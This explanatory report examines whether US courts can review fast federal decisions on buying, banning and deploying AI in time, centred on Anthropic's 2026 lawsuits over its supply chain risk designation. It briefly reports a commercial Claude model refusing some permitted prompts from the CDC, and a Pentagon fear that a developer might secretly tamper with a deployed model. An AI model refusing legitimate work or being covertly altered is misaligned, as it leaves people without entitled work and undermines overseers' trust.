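# Can courts review fast government decisions on buying, banning and deploying AI in time to matter?

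## How a government technology decision reaches a judge

Judicial review is the process by which a court decides whether a government body acted lawfully. In the United States, courts can review most federal agency decisions about technology, including which companies get contracts, which suppliers to exclude, which products to ban and which systems to use on the public. These decisions increasingly concern artificial intelligence, and officials can make them in days. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the technology of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, with six months to phase it out. Several agencies started at once, according to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing for government contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown.

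Lawsuits take months and sometimes years. By the time a judge rules, the contract may have run out, or the agency may have copied the data that the plaintiff wanted to protect. To deal with this delay, American judges can issue temporary orders before deciding a case. Whether review comes in time to matter depends largely on who can ask for such an order and what they have to prove to get it.

### Four kinds of decision and their routes to court

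Most suits against a federal agency rest on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 statute under which courts set aside agency actions that are unlawful, unreasoned or procedurally defective. *Judicial Review* (2019), the U.S. Code chapter containing the Act's rules on court review, allows anyone whom an agency's action has wronged or "adversely affected" to sue for a court order, but not for money damages. The Act applies only to federal agencies, so it does not cover a city police department's software. It also excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war", and it does not allow review where another statute rules it out or leaves the choice entirely to the agency.

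The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* sets two further conditions. The agency's action must normally be final, so courts generally can't review drafts or intermediate steps. If Congress has named a special court for the subject, the plaintiff must sue there; otherwise the case goes to a federal district court, the ordinary trial court. The Act contains no filing deadline, so the general six-year limit on civil suits against the United States applies, but in practice a plaintiff who wants to stop an action sues within days.

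A person subject to an agency's system, such as a benefits claimant whose file an algorithm scores, uses this default route and can add constitutional claims. The usual obstacle is standing, which requires the person suing to show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Standing is hardest to show when the program is secret.

If an agency bans a product such as an app, the maker can usually sue in district court, and so can users or businesses the ban harms. The exception is a ban under a statute in which Congress has set the court and the deadline for challenges.

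Excluding a supplier is more complicated because two statutes allow it, and challenges under each go to different courts. A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's products could endanger government systems, and it allows agencies to exclude that supplier. Under the older statute, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) can exclude a company from purchases for national security systems, such as those that command forces or form part of a weapon. The Secretary must first find in writing that this is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The company can challenge the finding in district court.

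The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers a wider range of information technology but provides a much narrower route to court. Under the review rules in the U.S. Code's *Public Contracts*, a supplier has 60 days from notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, and no other court below the Supreme Court may hear the claim. The government files the information the official relied on, but only the judges see classified material. The Pentagon used both statutes when it designated Anthropic in letters dated March 3, 2026. As Mayer Brown explained, the company therefore sued twice on March 9, in northern California and in the D.C. Circuit.

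The fourth kind of decision, a contract award, has the shortest deadlines and the fewest possible plaintiffs. A losing competitor can challenge the way an agency advertised or awarded the contract by filing a bid protest. The quicker place to file is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. According to GAO's *FAQs*, a company must generally protest an award within 10 calendar days of when it knew, or should have known, the grounds for protest. If it objects to the terms of the competition, it must file before initial proposals are due. The agency responds within 30 days, the company comments within 10 more, and GAO has 100 days in all to decide. If the protest succeeds, GAO issues a recommendation, and the agency tells GAO whether it will comply.

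To get a binding order, the company has to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which specializes in claims against the government. Under the U.S. Code's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, judges there apply the Administrative Procedure Act's standards and can halt a contract award, but the only money they can give a protester is the cost of preparing its bid. The same provision still lists district courts as an alternative, although their power over bid protests lapsed on January 1, 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Contract Bid Protests*, suits in the Court of Federal Claims tend to be slower and more expensive than GAO protests, and they do not bring the automatic pause on the contract that a GAO protest generally does.

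In both places, only an "interested party" can protest, meaning an actual or prospective bidder whose direct economic interest is at stake. The Federal Circuit (2025), which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, confirmed that reading in August 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that the rule shuts out proposed subcontractors at GAO. That would include an AI developer whose model is offered as part of another company's bid. The bidder must also show that the agency's mistake hurt it. Before an award, a "non-trivial competitive injury" that a court can redress is enough, according to the Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual*.

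### From complaint to appeal

A district court case begins with a complaint, which sets out the facts, the legal claims and the order the plaintiff wants. A plaintiff in a hurry also requests a temporary restraining order, which keeps the situation unchanged until the judge can hold a fuller hearing. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* allows a judge to issue one without hearing from the other side if sworn facts show that irreparable injury will occur before that side can be heard. Such an order expires after 14 days at most. The judge can extend it for the same period again for good cause, and for longer only if the other side agrees.

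The next step is the preliminary injunction, an order that stops or requires conduct while the lawsuit continues. The government must have notice of the request, and both sides normally file evidence and argue at a hearing. A judge may also merge this hearing with the trial, which is one of the few ways to reach a final decision sooner. Unlike the United States, a private plaintiff who wins an injunction must post security, in an amount the judge considers proper, to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong.

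Cases under the Administrative Procedure Act seldom go to trial. The agency files the administrative record, the documents its officials had before them when they decided, and the judge reviews the decision using that record. She asks whether the decision was arbitrary, exceeded the agency's powers, violated the Constitution or skipped a required procedure, not whether she would have made the same choice. Speed can hurt the government here, since an official who decided in a few days may have left few documents to support the decision.

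Both sides then usually ask for summary judgment, a ruling on the documents without a trial. If the agency loses, the judge may cancel the decision (vacatur) or leave it in force and send it back to the agency for correction. Either way, the agency can often reach the same result again with better reasons.

The losing side can appeal. When the United States is a party, every party has 60 days to appeal instead of the usual 30, under the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure's *Appeal As Of Right*. Either side can appeal a preliminary injunction before the case ends, and the government often does so within days. The government can also ask for a stay, an order that suspends a government decision or a lower court's ruling while a court reviews it. The Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure's *Stay or Injunction Pending Appeal* ordinarily require a party to ask the district judge first. A company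 that wins an injunction can therefore lose its protection long before any court finally decides the case.

The D.C. Circuit route for excluded suppliers skips the first half of this sequence, so there is no trial judge or restraining order. The supplier petitions a panel of three appeals judges, asks them for a stay, and then argues the case on the government's record.

### The tests for temporary relief

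The modern test for a preliminary injunction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). A plaintiff must show four things:

1. that it is likely to win the case in the end;
2. that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money or a later ruling could not put right;
3. that the balance of hardships between the two sides tips in its favor;
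4. that the order would serve the public interest.

The Navy had planned 14 training exercises off southern California with a type of sonar that environmental groups said injures whales and dolphins. The groups argued that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement first. The lower courts thought this claim would probably succeed and found irreparable harm nearly certain. Among other restrictions, they ordered the Navy to shut down the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, compared with the Navy's own limit of 200 yards.

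The U.S. Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions that the Navy had challenged. Chief Justice John Roberts criticized the lower courts for accepting a mere "possibility" of irreparable harm, when the plaintiff has to show that harm is likely. But the majority decided the case by weighing the competing interests. Senior officers had testified that the restrictions made realistic training impossible, and the majority held that the need to prepare crews for enemy submarines plainly outweighed the plaintiffs' interest in the animals. Roberts did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law, but he wrote that a similar permanent injunction would be wrong even if it had, because the plaintiffs could claim at most a right to the impact statement. He added, however, that military interests "do not always trump other considerations". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, preferred a sliding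 scale, which would let a plaintiff with a very strong claim get an injunction with less proof of harm. The Court ruled on November 12, 2008, less than three months before the series of exercises was due to end.

The test for a stay is similar. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the applicant must make a strong showing that it is likely to win and must show that it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay. The court then weighs the harm a stay would do to others, and the public interest. The first two factors matter most, and the last two merge when the government is the opponent. Unlike an injunction, which commands a person, a stay suspends the order that gives officials their authority. District judges also have this kind of power under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows a reviewing court to postpone the date an agency's decision takes effect.

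Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, wanted to remain in the United States while a court considered his challenge to his deportation. Roberts wrote that judges should not have to choose between "justice on the fly" and a careful ruling that arrives too late to help anyone. But he also held that deportation is not automatically an irreparable harm. Until 1996, leaving the country ended a person's case, so Congress had made most deportations wait for the court. After 1996, a deported person could continue the case from abroad and, if they won, return with their old immigration status restored. Whether a harm counts as irreparable therefore depends partly on what remedy the law offers afterwards. A purely financial loss ordinarily does not count, but it can for a company suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the company cannot recover lost revenue from the government.

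In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three D.C. Circuit judges applied this reasoning when they refused Anthropic a stay on April 8. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm because it had no way to recover its losses, and they called its legal questions "novel and difficult", but they thought the balance favored the government. They did not rule on the merits, and they left open whether the 2018 Act allows them to grant a stay at all. They did speed up the case, scheduling oral argument for May 19.

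An invented case shows how a company with an excellent claim can lose at this stage. Suppose a federal agency runs rescue helicopters and buys its dispatch software from a firm named Larkfield. A statute requires the agency to give 30 days' notice before it drops a supplier. The agency gives none, cancels the contract on a Monday and has its dispatchers on a rival system by Friday. Larkfield sues the following week. Nobody disputes that the agency gave no notice, so Larkfield will almost certainly win its case, but without an injunction it will lose $4 million that it can never recover. The agency's officials swear that a second change of software in the middle of wildfire season could delay rescues. The judge weighs $4 million against that risk and refuses the injunction. Eleven months later she rules that the agency broke the law, but by then Larkfield's contract would have expired anyway.

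If Larkfield had reached the judge on the Tuesday, the agency would have had to argue that keeping its existing software for a few more weeks was dangerous. The balance of harms would have been quite different, even though the legal claim would have been just as strong.

### The four dates and relief in time

Four dates make it possible to compare real cases:

1. The decision: the day on which officials sign or announce it.
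2. Its taking effect: the day from which people and agencies must act on it.
3. The first court relief: the first order that suspends or limits the decision. A hearing does not count, and neither does a ruling that refuses help.
4. The final ruling: the judgment that ends the dispute over legality. Some cases never get one, because the parties settle or because the case becomes moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer make a practical difference.

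The first two dates can be hard to separate. The Pentagon's letters to Anthropic were dated March 3, but several agencies had begun dropping the company's products right after the February 27 announcements. The damage to a supplier may therefore start with the announcement, before the formal notice. April 8 does not count as the third date in the D.C. Circuit case, because that day's order, issued 36 days after the letters, left the designation in force.

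Relief is timely if a court order takes effect before the decision does harm that a later ruling cannot undo. The deadline varies because harms become permanent at different speeds. This happens fastest when data is copied. Once an agency has given its staff access to private records, a judge can forbid further use and order deletion, but people have already read the files and may have passed them on. Only an order before the first access protects the data fully. An excluded supplier loses customers over weeks or months as they sign with competitors. If the supplier later wins in court, it becomes eligible again, but those customers may stay with the competitors.

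Replacing a system takes even longer and, as Larkfield's case illustrates, also makes the decision harder to reverse. Going back becomes more expensive and riskier as the agency moves its files, retrains its staff and lets the old contract lapse. A judge weighing the hardships counts that expense and risk in the government's favor. So when a plaintiff waits, more of the harm happens and an order to stop the rest becomes harder to get.

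A slow case can still end in time if the decision is on hold until the court rules. A court can order this through a stay or an injunction, and sometimes the agency agrees to wait. The Administrative Procedure Act expressly allows an agency to postpone its own action during judicial review, and a plaintiff who gets the agency to agree to this in the first week may not need an emergency order.

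## The order against Anthropic: the injunction in San Francisco

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without a human decision. The Pentagon did not object at first. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

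The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract.

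Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

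### The directives and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social his order that agencies stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X, directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that, effective immediately, no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The President had not mentioned this contractor ban, under which a firm that made boots for the army could not have used Claude to answer its customers' emails.

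Agencies began complying within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended every Anthropic model on its shared AI platform that Friday. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced it was dropping Anthropic's products, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed on Saturday and the Treasury on Monday, when the Energy Department's nuclear security agency also issued stop-work orders.

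The paperwork came afterwards. On that same Monday, March 2, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a four-page memo explaining why Anthropic was a risk. He had also been negotiating the contract with Amodei. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation that same day. The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

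Anthropic received two letters on March 4 because Hegseth had used two statutes. One letter cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress first passed as part of the defense authorization act for 2011. It covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system or plant harmful functions in it. Besides making the written findings on necessity and milder measures, the Secretary must first consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute gives the Secretary no power over purchases by civilian agencies or a contractor's unrelated business.

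The other letter cited 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the 2018 Act, so a challenge to that letter had to go to the D.C. Circuit. The San Francisco suit, filed on March 9, covered the § 3252 designation, Trump's order and the contractor ban.

### Seventeen days to an injunction

Anthropic asked for a temporary restraining order on the day it sued. Judge Rita Lin held a conference with the lawyers the next day and decided to treat the request as one for a preliminary injunction instead, so that both sides had time to file evidence. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a post on the forum LessWrong with the text of her March opinion, includes the timetable. Anthropic did not learn the reasons for its designation until the government responded on March 17 and attached Michael's memo. The company answered on March 20 with sworn statements about how its technology works. Michael replied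 to those statements on the morning of March 24, and Lin held the hearing that afternoon.

Without a restraining order, Anthropic had no protection during those two weeks, but the extra time led to admissions that a rushed hearing might have missed. The government's lawyer told Lin that the contractor ban had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When she asked why Hegseth had announced it, he answered, "I don't know." He also acknowledged that, as far as he was aware, the Pentagon knew of no way for Anthropic to change its installed models without consent. The government still would not agree to an order blocking the contractor ban.

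Lin granted the injunction on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued and 27 days after the directives. She put it on hold for seven days to give the government time to appeal, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported. The directives therefore stayed in force for 34 days, until April 2.

The district court's three-page *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's order and the Pentagon from enforcing the contractor ban or the § 3252 designation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, Lin also postponed the effective date of both of Hegseth's actions. She required Anthropic to post security of only $100.

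The injunction was meant to return everyone to where they stood on February 27, before the posts. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could switch to other AI suppliers if it followed ordinary procurement law, which Anthropic had never disputed. Anthropic regained the right to compete for business with agencies and contractors, but only partly, because the § 4713 designation remained in force.

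### What Anthropic had lost by then

Before the dispute, Anthropic expected several hundred million dollars in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026. Its executives said in sworn statements that in the days after the directives, deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled, prospective clients pulled out of negotiations and some customers ended their contracts. More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what the measures meant for them. Law firms told government contractors to check where they depended on Anthropic and prepare alternatives. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

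These accounts come from Anthropic, but the government did not rebut them, and trade associations for government contractors also described cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships. The government later pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave that little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures, but the growth does suggest that most of the damage was still reversible on March 26. Anthropic estimated that the measures would have cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they had stayed in place. Lin could lift the ban, but she could not make customers that had already left, such as the Food and Drug Administration's contractor, switch back.

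### Punishment or a contract dispute

The government appealed the injunction on April 2, but Lin refused to pause the case during the appeal, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). In June both sides asked for summary judgment. Parloff, a journalist for the legal publication Lawfare, posted a live account of the hearing in late July. On August 27, Lin issued a 59-page ruling in Anthropic's favor on four of its five claims.

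Lin's central finding was retaliation under the First Amendment. A plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the official response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin relied mostly on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

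The government replied that refusing a contract term is business conduct, not speech, and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without any public statement. It noted that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, but the Pentagon acted only after he rejected its terms. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating after his public statements, which would be odd if it aimed to punish him for them.

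Lin found two weaknesses in the government's argument. First, the restrictions had been in place for about two years, and nobody had called them a security risk until the dispute became public. Second, the government had changed its position. In March its lawyers wrote that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had accepted the term. By the summer they were arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, a fear that signing would not have removed. Lin thought officials had continued negotiating because they wanted a quiet deal while also making a public example of the company. The evidence supports that reading, but others are possible, and courts often leave disputes about motive for trial. An appeal could well focus on her decision to settle the question without a trial.

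Judges give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or a customer, weighing its practical needs against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply. A customer can end a contract, but Hegseth had told other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic, and the President had banned it across the government. Lin added that Anthropic would win under the lenient test too.

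Lin also had to address a recent ruling for the government by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews her decisions. A union had argued that an executive order was retaliation, citing hostile remarks in talking points issued with it. The appeals judges found a legitimate security basis for the order and thought the remarks were not enough to support the union's claim. Lin distinguished that ruling because, in Anthropic's case, the hostile language appeared in the orders themselves.

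### No warning and a four-page memo

The second constitutional violation was the lack of notice. The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process generally entitles a company to a warning and a chance to respond before officials label it a security risk and take away its right to compete for government work. The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or go to court afterwards. Lin agreed that later review can be enough in a real emergency, such as when officials freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. But the Pentagon had used Claude under the disputed terms for more than a year, and it had given itself six months to stop.

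A warning would probably have made a difference, because Anthropic could have corrected an error in Michael's memo by letter before any agency cut off Claude. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. According to the company's unrebutted evidence, it can't do either. Once the Pentagon has a model running on its systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. An update means replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new one first. Michael repeated the claim about a shutdown in a sworn statement on March 17 but left it out of the one he signed a week later. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that live access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

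Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in § 3252. Michael had reasoned that the company's restrictions created such a risk by giving it an "operational veto." But Congress wrote the definition to address sabotage and hidden defects, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth's designation included the standard sentence that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered one. His notices to six congressional committees were identical and lacked the required discussion. The risk assessment came from Michael, not from the under secretary for intelligence. The government said Michael's office had taken over AI risk assessments after a reorganization and that the errors had made no difference. Lin answered that the regulation still named the under secretary,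 and that Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.

Finally, Lin found the designation arbitrary and probably a pretext. Michael had finished the memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result. Apart from one vendor's report, which did not support the claimed risks, every document behind the designation dated from March 2 or 3 or was written for the lawsuit. The government cited a 2022 Supreme Court decision that let an official favor an outcome from the start, but she noted that the agency in that case had spent six weeks on its review. She also relied on Michael's friendly email of March 4 and noted that officials had since discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, though such discussions were hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

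### Trust, deference and "housekeeping"

By August the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its main argument. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and a commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Pentagon concluded from all this that Anthropic might one day supply a model it had secretly tampered with.

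The argument has some force. Nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, so a buyer depends on the developer's good faith more than it would with most equipment. A military buyer has reason to worry about a developer with firm views on which operations are acceptable. Courts also defer to officials most when the officials are predicting security threats, and the government asked Lin to defer here.

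She accepted the principle but said that even the greatest deference could not make up for missing evidence. Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, and the company had worked with the health agency to fix the refusals. The Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic had ever tried or planned to interfere. It also controlled when any new model went into use, and offered no evidence that its tests would miss a tampered one. Her ruling depends heavily on that lack of evidence about testing. The question would have been harder if the government had submitted expert evidence that such tests can miss hidden flaws. On the constitutional claims, she held that courts must decide for themselves what the First Amendment means, even when national security is at stake.

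The civilian agencies offered a more modest defense, describing their actions as "internal IT housekeeping", a routine choice among software products. Lin rejected this for eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the General Services Administration, because they had announced they were carrying out the President's order and had shut Anthropic out completely. Five others, among them NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, won on this claim because the evidence showed only interim steps. Four more, including the Federal Reserve Board, had taken no action and won on every claim.

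Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had no legal power to issue the order. It had mentioned several procurement statutes in passing, but Judge Lin held that a president's act is not unconstitutional just because it exceeds a statute, and that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly lacked constitutional authority. Lin barred the agencies from enforcing the order because it punished speech and came without notice. Whether a president may tell every agency to drop a supplier for a lawful reason remains open.

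### The final remedy and the appeal

Lin declared the measures unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, she also vacated the § 3252 designation, the contractor ban and the steps agencies had taken to implement Trump's order. The government had asked her to send the designation back for correction while leaving it in force. She refused because the errors were serious and the government had shown no harm from more than five months without the designation. She explained that vacating the measures would not be enough on its own, because it would not stop agencies from carrying out Trump's order again. As in March, agencies remained free to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

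The judgment came exactly six months after the directives, when the phase-out period would have ended. Without the March injunction, Anthropic would have won its case just as its last federal users were due to leave.

The government's decision not to ask the Ninth Circuit for an emergency stay also affected the outcome. Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported the appeal on April 2, the day the injunction took effect. The government may have seen little need for a stay, since the Pentagon could still change suppliers and the injunction did not affect the other designation. In August it asked Lin to delay the permanent injunction for seven days. She refused, because the government had complied with the earlier order for months and could not point to any harm.

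The Ninth Circuit has not ruled on the government's appeal. It gave the government until April 30 to file its arguments, according to the Associated Press' *Trump admin appeals ruling that blocked action in Anthropic dispute* (2026). On April 22 the government asked it to wait for the Washington case, which raised overlapping issues and was moving faster. The court agreed and told the government to file again within 21 days after that case is resolved. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation, and on October 13 Anthropic asked all of that court's active judges to rehear the case (a rehearing en banc). That request was still pending in November.

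The April appeal concerns only the preliminary injunction, and such an appeal ordinarily becomes moot once a permanent injunction replaces the preliminary one. To contest the August judgment, the government would need to file a new appeal within 60 days, by October 26. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's October 19 summary listed only the April appeal and described it as ongoing.

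## The order against Anthropic: the national-security ruling in Washington

Judge Lin's injunction did not cover the exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which Anthropic was challenging in the D.C. Circuit with many of the same arguments. The company never obtained temporary relief there, and on September 25, 200 days after filing its petition, it lost by two votes to one.

### How an agency excludes a supplier

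Section 4713, part of the 2018 Act, lets the head of an agency refuse contracts with a supplier and forbid other contractors to use that supplier in their work for the agency. Officials rarely use it, as Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, noted in its account of the case. The ordinary procedure has four steps:

1. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend action against a supplier.
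2. The agency notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to respond.
3. The head of the agency finds in writing that national security requires the exclusion as a way to reduce supply chain risk, and that nothing milder is reasonably available. The finding must also say which kinds of action it allows.
4. The agency takes those actions.

If the head of the agency finds that an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, the agency can exclude the supplier before giving it notice and a chance to respond. The agency must then provide both as soon as practicable.

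Hegseth used the shortcut. According to a court brief by Anthropic (2026), the company did not see the written determination until March 19, 15 days after the notice arrived. Anthropic later complained that Hegseth had justified the urgency in one sentence. His claim of urgency also fits poorly with the Pentagon's order to remove Claude, which gave its offices 180 days. The normal 30-day response period would have taken only a sixth of that time. But the Pentagon may have wanted to stop new work with Claude at once, even though replacing the installed copies would take longer.

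A supplier can challenge its exclusion only by petitioning the D.C. Circuit under 41 U.S.C. § 1327. The government suggested that this section also prevents that court from granting a stay. The judges left the question open because they refused Anthropic's stay for other reasons. Anthropic's position is supported by *Scripps-Howard Radio v. FCC* (1942), where the Supreme Court held that the same appeals court could stay an FCC order even though the statute providing for review did not mention stays. But Congress restricted review tightly in the 2018 Act, which gives the government some basis to argue that Congress meant to restrict temporary relief as well.

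If the government is right, an agency that claims urgency can exclude a supplier without a hearing, and the D.C. Circuit cannot protect the supplier, however strong its claim, until it issues a final decision.

### National-security deference

Judges give considerable weight to the executive's judgment about threats and military needs. Four Supreme Court decisions show how this deference works at different stages of a case.

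In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), Thomas Egan had lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance, largely because of his criminal record. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints. The Supreme Court held that the board could not second-guess the denial, because a clearance decision is a prediction about how someone will behave, and outsiders are badly placed to make it. But the Court left Congress free to provide for such review, and Congress did so in the 2018 Act. *Egan* therefore supports deference to the Pentagon's view of a supplier, but judges can still review that view.

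In *Winter*, the Navy sonar case, deference affected the remedy, because senior officers' testimony decided the balance of harms.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court deferred to the government on national security in a free-speech case. American activists wanted to teach two groups on the government's terrorist list, one Kurdish and one Tamil, to pursue their aims peacefully. A federal statute made such training a crime, and the Court upheld it 6–3. Chief Justice Roberts deferred to the conclusion of Congress and the executive that even peaceful training can help terrorists, and did not require detailed proof. He added that courts do not defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment. A judge applying this decision therefore has to separate officials' factual judgments about a threat, which get deference, from their interpretation of the Constitution.

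In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the President had restricted entry from several mostly Muslim countries, and the challengers cited his hostile statements about Muslims as evidence of his motive. Five of the nine justices upheld the policy because security concerns unrelated to religious hostility could reasonably explain it. Under that approach, an official's hostile words count for much less than in an ordinary retaliation case. But the decision was about admitting foreigners, where courts are especially deferential, and the President acted after several agencies had conducted a worldwide review. Hegseth, by contrast, was excluding an American company based on a four-page memo.

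### The balance of harms in April

Anthropic filed its emergency motion for a stay on March 11. The D.C. Circuit denied it on April 8, four weeks later, citing *Trump v. Hawaii* for the principle that judges do not lightly override the Pentagon on national security.

The panel treated almost all of Anthropic's harm as financial. The judges reasoned that an earlier hearing would have helped the company only by letting it try to save contracts, and that Anthropic had not shown that the designation kept it from speaking. They also quoted Amodei against the company. He had publicly assured customers that the "vast majority" of them would be unaffected, and had told employees that the public saw Anthropic as heroes and that its app was second in the App Store. The judges still thought the losses could be significant, particularly if other agencies copied the Pentagon.

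The panel weighed those losses against the needs of a military in an active conflict. The Pentagon depended on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, the two sides had recently disagreed about its use in military operations, and relations were by then openly hostile. The panel thought a stay would make the military prolong its dealings with an "unwanted vendor".

The last point is open to question, because a stay would have suspended the designation without necessarily requiring the Pentagon to buy anything. Lin's injunction had already blocked a designation while letting the Pentagon replace Claude under ordinary procurement law. Anthropic also pointed out that the Pentagon was demanding up to six more months of service from Claude while forbidding contractors to use it. The panel's worry about contractors is harder to dismiss, since a stay would have let them keep building Claude into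 military systems while the case continued. The Pentagon could have tried to prevent that through the terms of each contract, but that would have taken longer.

The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the April order kept contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. They could still use Claude for other customers. Together, the two cases left Anthropic able to sell to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon.

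### An expedited case

In the same April order, the judges agreed to expedite the case, setting a five-week schedule for written arguments. They told both sides to address three questions. The first two were whether the court had jurisdiction and whether the Pentagon had yet taken any specific "covered procurement action" against Anthropic. These mattered because § 1327 bars every other court from hearing such a challenge. If Hegseth's determination had not counted as a reviewable action, Anthropic might have been excluded in practice with no court able to hear its claim. The third question was whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

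| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the petition |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Anthropic petitions the D.C. Circuit | 0 |
| March 11 | Anthropic asks for an emergency stay | 2 |
| April 8 | The panel denies the stay and speeds up the case | 30 |
| May 19 | Oral argument | 71 |
| June 3 | Hegseth refuses to reconsider the exclusion | 86 |
| September 2 | The 180-day removal period ends | 177 |
| September 25 | The panel rules for the Pentagon | 200 |

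Each side had 15 minutes to argue. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, sharply criticized the designation.

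The case slowed down after the hearing. The D.C. Circuit's docket shows that the judges ordered extra written arguments two days later, and the parties got a week's extension to file them. After Hegseth's June decision, the court joined a second petition from Anthropic to the first on June 24 and ordered another round of filings, which lasted until August 3. Henderson would have refused that round. The ruling came 129 days after the argument, nearly twice as long as the case had taken to reach argument.

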